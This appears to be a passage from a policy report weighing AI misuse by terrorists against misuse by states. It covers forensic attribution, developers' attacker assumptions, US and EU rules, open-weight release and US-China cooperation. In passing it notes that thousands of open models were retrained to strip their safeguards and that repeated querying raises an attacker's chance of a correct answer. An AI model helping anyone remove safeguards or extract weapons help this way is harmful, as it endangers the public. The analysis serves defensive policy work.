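Attribution works best against the attackers that other measures barely affect. The invented government that disguised a pathogen release as a natural outbreak would have held back if it had thought its chance of being traced was above 12.5%. Forensic science that raised that chance from 10% to 15% would therefore change its decision. Better tracing would not deter the terrorist group in the other example, because it had too little to lose.

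Sherwood-Randall's report proposes turning a US intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service. The service would keep a reference library of the identifying traces left by laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens. This could also help against insiders, since investigators would be more likely to trace a microbe to the laboratory it came from.

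Attributing an attack quickly is dangerous if the attribution is wrong. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist after the anthrax letters. If a government blamed the wrong country within days, while the public was pressing it to retaliate, it could start a war. Attribution can deter attackers only if they believe they would be identified, so governments also have an incentive to overstate how good their forensics are.

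### Whom the rules have in view

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Many describe someone with limited training. Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert", G42's to a person with only introductory biology experience, and OpenAI's to novices with a basic technical background. Anthropic and Meta also describe well-resourced teams. In the passages Zhang quotes, only Google DeepMind refers to states by name. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker.

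A test can be realistic only for a particular attacker, so Zhang objects that terms such as "well-resourced" often go undefined. An attacker with time and money, for example, can ask a model the same question many times. If the model answers a hard question correctly 3% of the time, five tries give a 14% chance of at least one correct answer, and 100 tries give a 95% chance. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer, which gives experts another advantage. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have disclosed the least about which attackers they are guarding against, even though they can't recall a model after releasing it.

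California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a person closely supervises.

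New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires much the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but allows only 72 hours for reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers help with weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it agree to protect their models against insiders, outside non-state attackers and any others they expect. The EU's AI Act also bans some uses by governments, such as social scoring, but exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

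These rules are sensible for companies, which can do a good deal to hinder novices. But the rules would not have prevented surveillance like Mali's, and they do not bind a government that trains its own model for its spies or soldiers. Repression calls for other safeguards, such as courts that insist on warrants and independent inspectors who can examine the software, though these work only where rulers cannot ignore them.

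### Whether planners have the wrong attacker in mind

Some critics argue that AI companies plan too much for a lone amateur who makes a virus and too little for organised groups and states. They also argue that tests of a model's virology ability are a poor guide to whether it could help with other weapons, because the technical steps are different. The frameworks Zhang surveyed partly support the first criticism. The second also seems right, since a model that is weak in virology could still teach chemistry well.

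Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece from September 2026, makes a similar complaint about guns and bombs. It compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks, which killed 130. It attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. It argues that companies should give conventional weapons as much weight as weapons of mass destruction, and refuse more requests to translate weapons manuals or design spare parts.

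Giving conventional attacks and epidemics equal weight is hard to justify. The Paris attacks killed 116 more people than the San Bernardino attack. If AI made ten attacks a year that much deadlier, it would add 1,160 deaths a year. An extra one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people would add an expected 10,000 deaths a year, as many as making about 86 attacks that much deadlier. But the conventional danger is far more certain, since Boko Haram has already used AI to plan attacks. Companies can also test for this kind of help fairly cheaply.

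The piece also proposes that companies work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, even if the users have not broken the company's rules. That could prevent some attacks, but if no court has to approve it, it could also let the agencies look through millions of people's private questions.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a different bias, in which national security thinkers tend to look first at rivalry between states, especially with China. It adds that AI companies often stress the same rivalry, partly because the government is their customer and regulator. Both complaints can be true, because companies write frameworks about amateurs while defence ministries plan for wars with great powers. This makes it easy to overlook small trained teams and proxies, even though they probably gain a lot from AI.

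The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Antonia Juelich, Stephen Casper and others, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to such an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. In an interview, Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the cause of a very large one to be either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

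Casper's forecast covers most of the possibilities, but it does imply that terrorists are unlikely to defeat strong safeguards. If he is right, the company with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average one. The predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks. A massacre planned with a chatbot and carried out with rifles would also count as major by death toll alone, and it may well happen first.

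### Keeping strong models in few hands

Restricting the strongest models to a few organizations keeps them from terrorists, but leaves them with the governments and companies best placed to seize power. This is the main conflict between protecting people from private attackers and protecting them from states.

The best argument for restriction is that nobody can reverse an open release. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had retrained to remove their safeguards. Filtering a model's training data can make this retraining roughly ten times harder, but he says determined users can still succeed. Sharing a model's files with a limited group is safer than publishing them, though *The Closing Window* warns that authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

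Restricting access to models may only delay misuse. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on one coding leaderboard. A delay is still valuable if governments use it to set up DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment, but much less so if they do nothing.

Opponents of restriction point out that a ban in one country would not bind other countries. Hsu, in *China’s AI Has Winning Formula*, argues that America and its allies should answer Chinese open-weight models by building their own. CEPA describes a letter in which technology companies rejected a ban on open weights, and says OpenAI signed it a few days later. Those companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, as do companies that sell access to closed models.

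The argument about power is more fundamental. Restricting access to models makes it more likely that a few people will have sole use of the best AI, which is one route to an AI-enabled coup. An opposition party, a newspaper or a small country can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and outside researchers can search it for hidden loyalties. In the United States, restriction has also given officials an early look at the strongest models. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, an executive order set up 30 days of voluntary government oversight before release.

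But open release also helps repressive governments. Mali's surveillance platform runs on a local model that Anthropic cannot control. A government gets more out of the same model than its opponents do, because it has more chips and can arrest people, so publishing a model does not by itself restore a balance of power.

Which measures people would put first depends a good deal on what they fear most. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives most weight to the risk of AI systems taking control from humans, and acknowledges that this largely determines its conclusions about open models that could help make weapons. People who mainly fear dictators or terrorists also reach conclusions that depend largely on that fear.

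Suppose publishing a dangerous model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, while restricting it to a few actors adds x points to the yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be ten times as bad should favour restriction only if x is below 0.05. Nobody can measure x, and the factor of ten is a value judgement.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that a model need not be either open or closed. A developer can let the public use a model through its own servers without releasing the files, or publish a version that has learned little about dangerous viruses. The most defensible policy seems to be to withhold only models that tests show would substantially help with mass-casualty weapons, and to let independent auditors see how companies and governments use the models they withhold. Withholding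 every powerful model would restrict freedom and research much more, and would do little extra to stop a plague.

### Resilience against both kinds of attacker

Sherwood-Randall argues that threats of punishment and ordinary defences are no longer enough against biological attacks. She proposes "deterrence by resilience", which means making adversaries doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. The United States would monitor wastewater nationwide, using sequencing that can detect unknown organisms as well as listed ones. It would also keep factories and clinical trials ready for an emergency, much as the government arranges to borrow airliners in wartime. In this report's terms, her proposal is mostly deterrence by denial combined with better attribution.

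Limiting the damage from an attack could deter a government that expects to escape detection. In the invented example, the government attacks because its gain of 10 exceeds its expected loss of 8. If a fast medical response halved the damage, and the gain also fell by half to 5, the government would not attack.

In one of Sherwood-Randall's own scenarios, a government secretly vaccinates its people and then releases a disease in America just before a war, so that American forces can't deploy. This attack is harder to deter because the attacker might need only a few weeks of disorder. A vaccine that arrived after three months would save many lives but would not deter the attack, whereas protective equipment that soldiers already had might.

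Deterrence by resilience would have less effect on private attackers. A group that wants fear and publicity may get them even from an outbreak that doctors quickly contain. An apocalyptic cult would probably attempt an attack anyway. Sherwood-Randall agrees that lone attackers are harder to deter, which is one reason she thinks preparing to respond is so important.

The response can still save lives after deterrence has failed. If infections double every four days, spotting an outbreak 12 days sooner means doctors begin with an eighth as many people infected. This holds whether the source was a state, a cult or an accident, so nobody has to settle which attacker is more dangerous before paying for early detection.

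Goldsmith doubts that Congress will act without strong presidential leadership, and notes that the programme would give the government more power to monitor people and laboratories. Wastewater monitoring is fairly mild because each sample mixes waste from many people, but lists of suspicious biologists would be much more intrusive. Sherwood-Randall says the deterrent effect requires all the parts of the programme to work together. That is a weakness if Congress funds only some of them, though a partial programme would still reduce deaths.

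Resilience of this kind is a remedy for disease only. It does nothing about repression or a nuclear war.

### What the United States and China could do together

A terrorist could use a Chinese model to attack an American city, or an American model to attack a Chinese city, so the two governments share an interest in making both countries' models safe. In the Brookings collection, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. He proposes common limits on model outputs about cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse the models.

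Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might lose the United States its lead. Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alert channel could also serve as the hotline Chan proposes for disguised attacks, which would help against both states and non-state groups.

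Proposals differ on how much talks between the US and China should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point to a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled and want a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and open-source policy. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open-weight models are a good subject for cooperation, because rules that each country makes alone will become harder to align. The modest agenda is more likely to survive, but it leaves out open-weight models, which are the easiest way for a private group to get a strong model without filters.

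China may restrict its models for its own reasons. Hsu says Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to some of the country's most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests that the United States could forbid sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models that have not passed safety tests. This would stop some novices from finding dangerous models, but it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

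Neither the US nor China is likely to give up its own dangerous uses of AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* makes this point about cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, among other uses. Zheng replies, in effect, that they don't need to, because the aim is to keep such capabilities from third parties. An agreement with that aim would be easier to reach, but it would provide almost no protection against either government.

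Sharing the names of suspects is risky because governments disagree about who is a terrorist. China, for example, often describes its campaign against Uyghurs as counterterrorism, so an American agency that shared lists of suspicious users with China might help it find dissidents. Sharing descriptions of attackers' methods without names would avoid most of that risk and still help companies improve their filters.

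Zheng also thinks cooperation between two countries would not be enough. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons relied partly on controlling scarce materials, but AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Qi recommends starting with small, specific projects and building trust through repeated contact. That is slow, but an alert channel and a few shared tests require little trust.

### Three ways to set priorities

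One way to set priorities is to put the threat with the highest expected harm first. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and says it should do the same for severe AI risks. But analysts may leave out the worst possibilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) observes that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience, and proposes writing and refining catastrophic scenarios before estimating how likely and how costly each would be.

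Another method is to start with the threats that deterrence does not cover, which is close to the reasoning of strategists who put terrorists first. This helps in choosing a remedy, because it identifies attackers whom further threats would not deter, but it can mislead about which remaining danger is largest. Suppose that without deterrence, states would carry out one catastrophic attack a year and terrorists 0.005. If threats of retaliation prevent 99% of the state attacks and none of the terrorist ones, states still carry out 0.01 attacks a year, twice as many as terrorists.

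The third approach ranks measures instead of attackers, by what an extra dollar or hour of work on each would achieve. A measure that works on several threats gets credit for all of them. The table uses invented costs and effects. The expected deaths come from the earlier worked example, in the case with AI but without a contagious non-state weapon. They are 5,000 a year from non-state biological attacks, 50,000 from state biological attacks and 100,000 from the added risk of nuclear war.

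| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Lives saved a year | Lives saved per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert channel between rivals | $10 million | 0.5% fewer deaths from the added war risk | 500 | 50,000 |
| DNA-order screening | $100 million | 30% fewer deaths from non-state biological attacks | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Disease monitoring and response | $10 billion | 10% fewer deaths from all biological attacks | 5,500 | 550 |

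With these figures, the three methods give different priorities. Ranking by expected harm puts war first, although the alert channel removes only a tiny part of that risk. Ranking by gaps in deterrence puts non-state attackers first, which makes DNA screening the priority. Ranking by value for money puts the alert channel first, although disease monitoring saves the most lives in total.

The ranking depends on the assumptions. If non-state attackers could use a contagious agent and caused 500,000 deaths a year, DNA screening would save 150,000 lives a year and be by far the most cost-effective measure. Counting natural pandemics also raises the value of monitoring. If such a pandemic kills 15 million people once every 50 years on average, that is 300,000 deaths a year. Monitoring that cut this toll by 10% would save another 30,000 lives a year, over five times as many as it saves from attacks.

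The two cheap measures together cost about 1% as much as disease monitoring, so a government hardly has to choose between them. It should probably adopt both at once, then spend most of the larger budget on monitoring and response, which help against any attacker and are useful even if nobody attacks. Companies should meanwhile protect their most dangerous models against theft, because no government can recover stolen model files.

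The table does not include repression, and a planner who counted only deaths might approve a surveillance system that saved a few hundred people from terrorists each year. A simple safeguard is to reject any measure against private attackers that gives a government lasting power over its citizens, unless a court or another independent body can stop its use. DNA screening would easily pass this test, but a programme that read everyone's conversations with chatbots would pass only if such a body had real power to shut it down.
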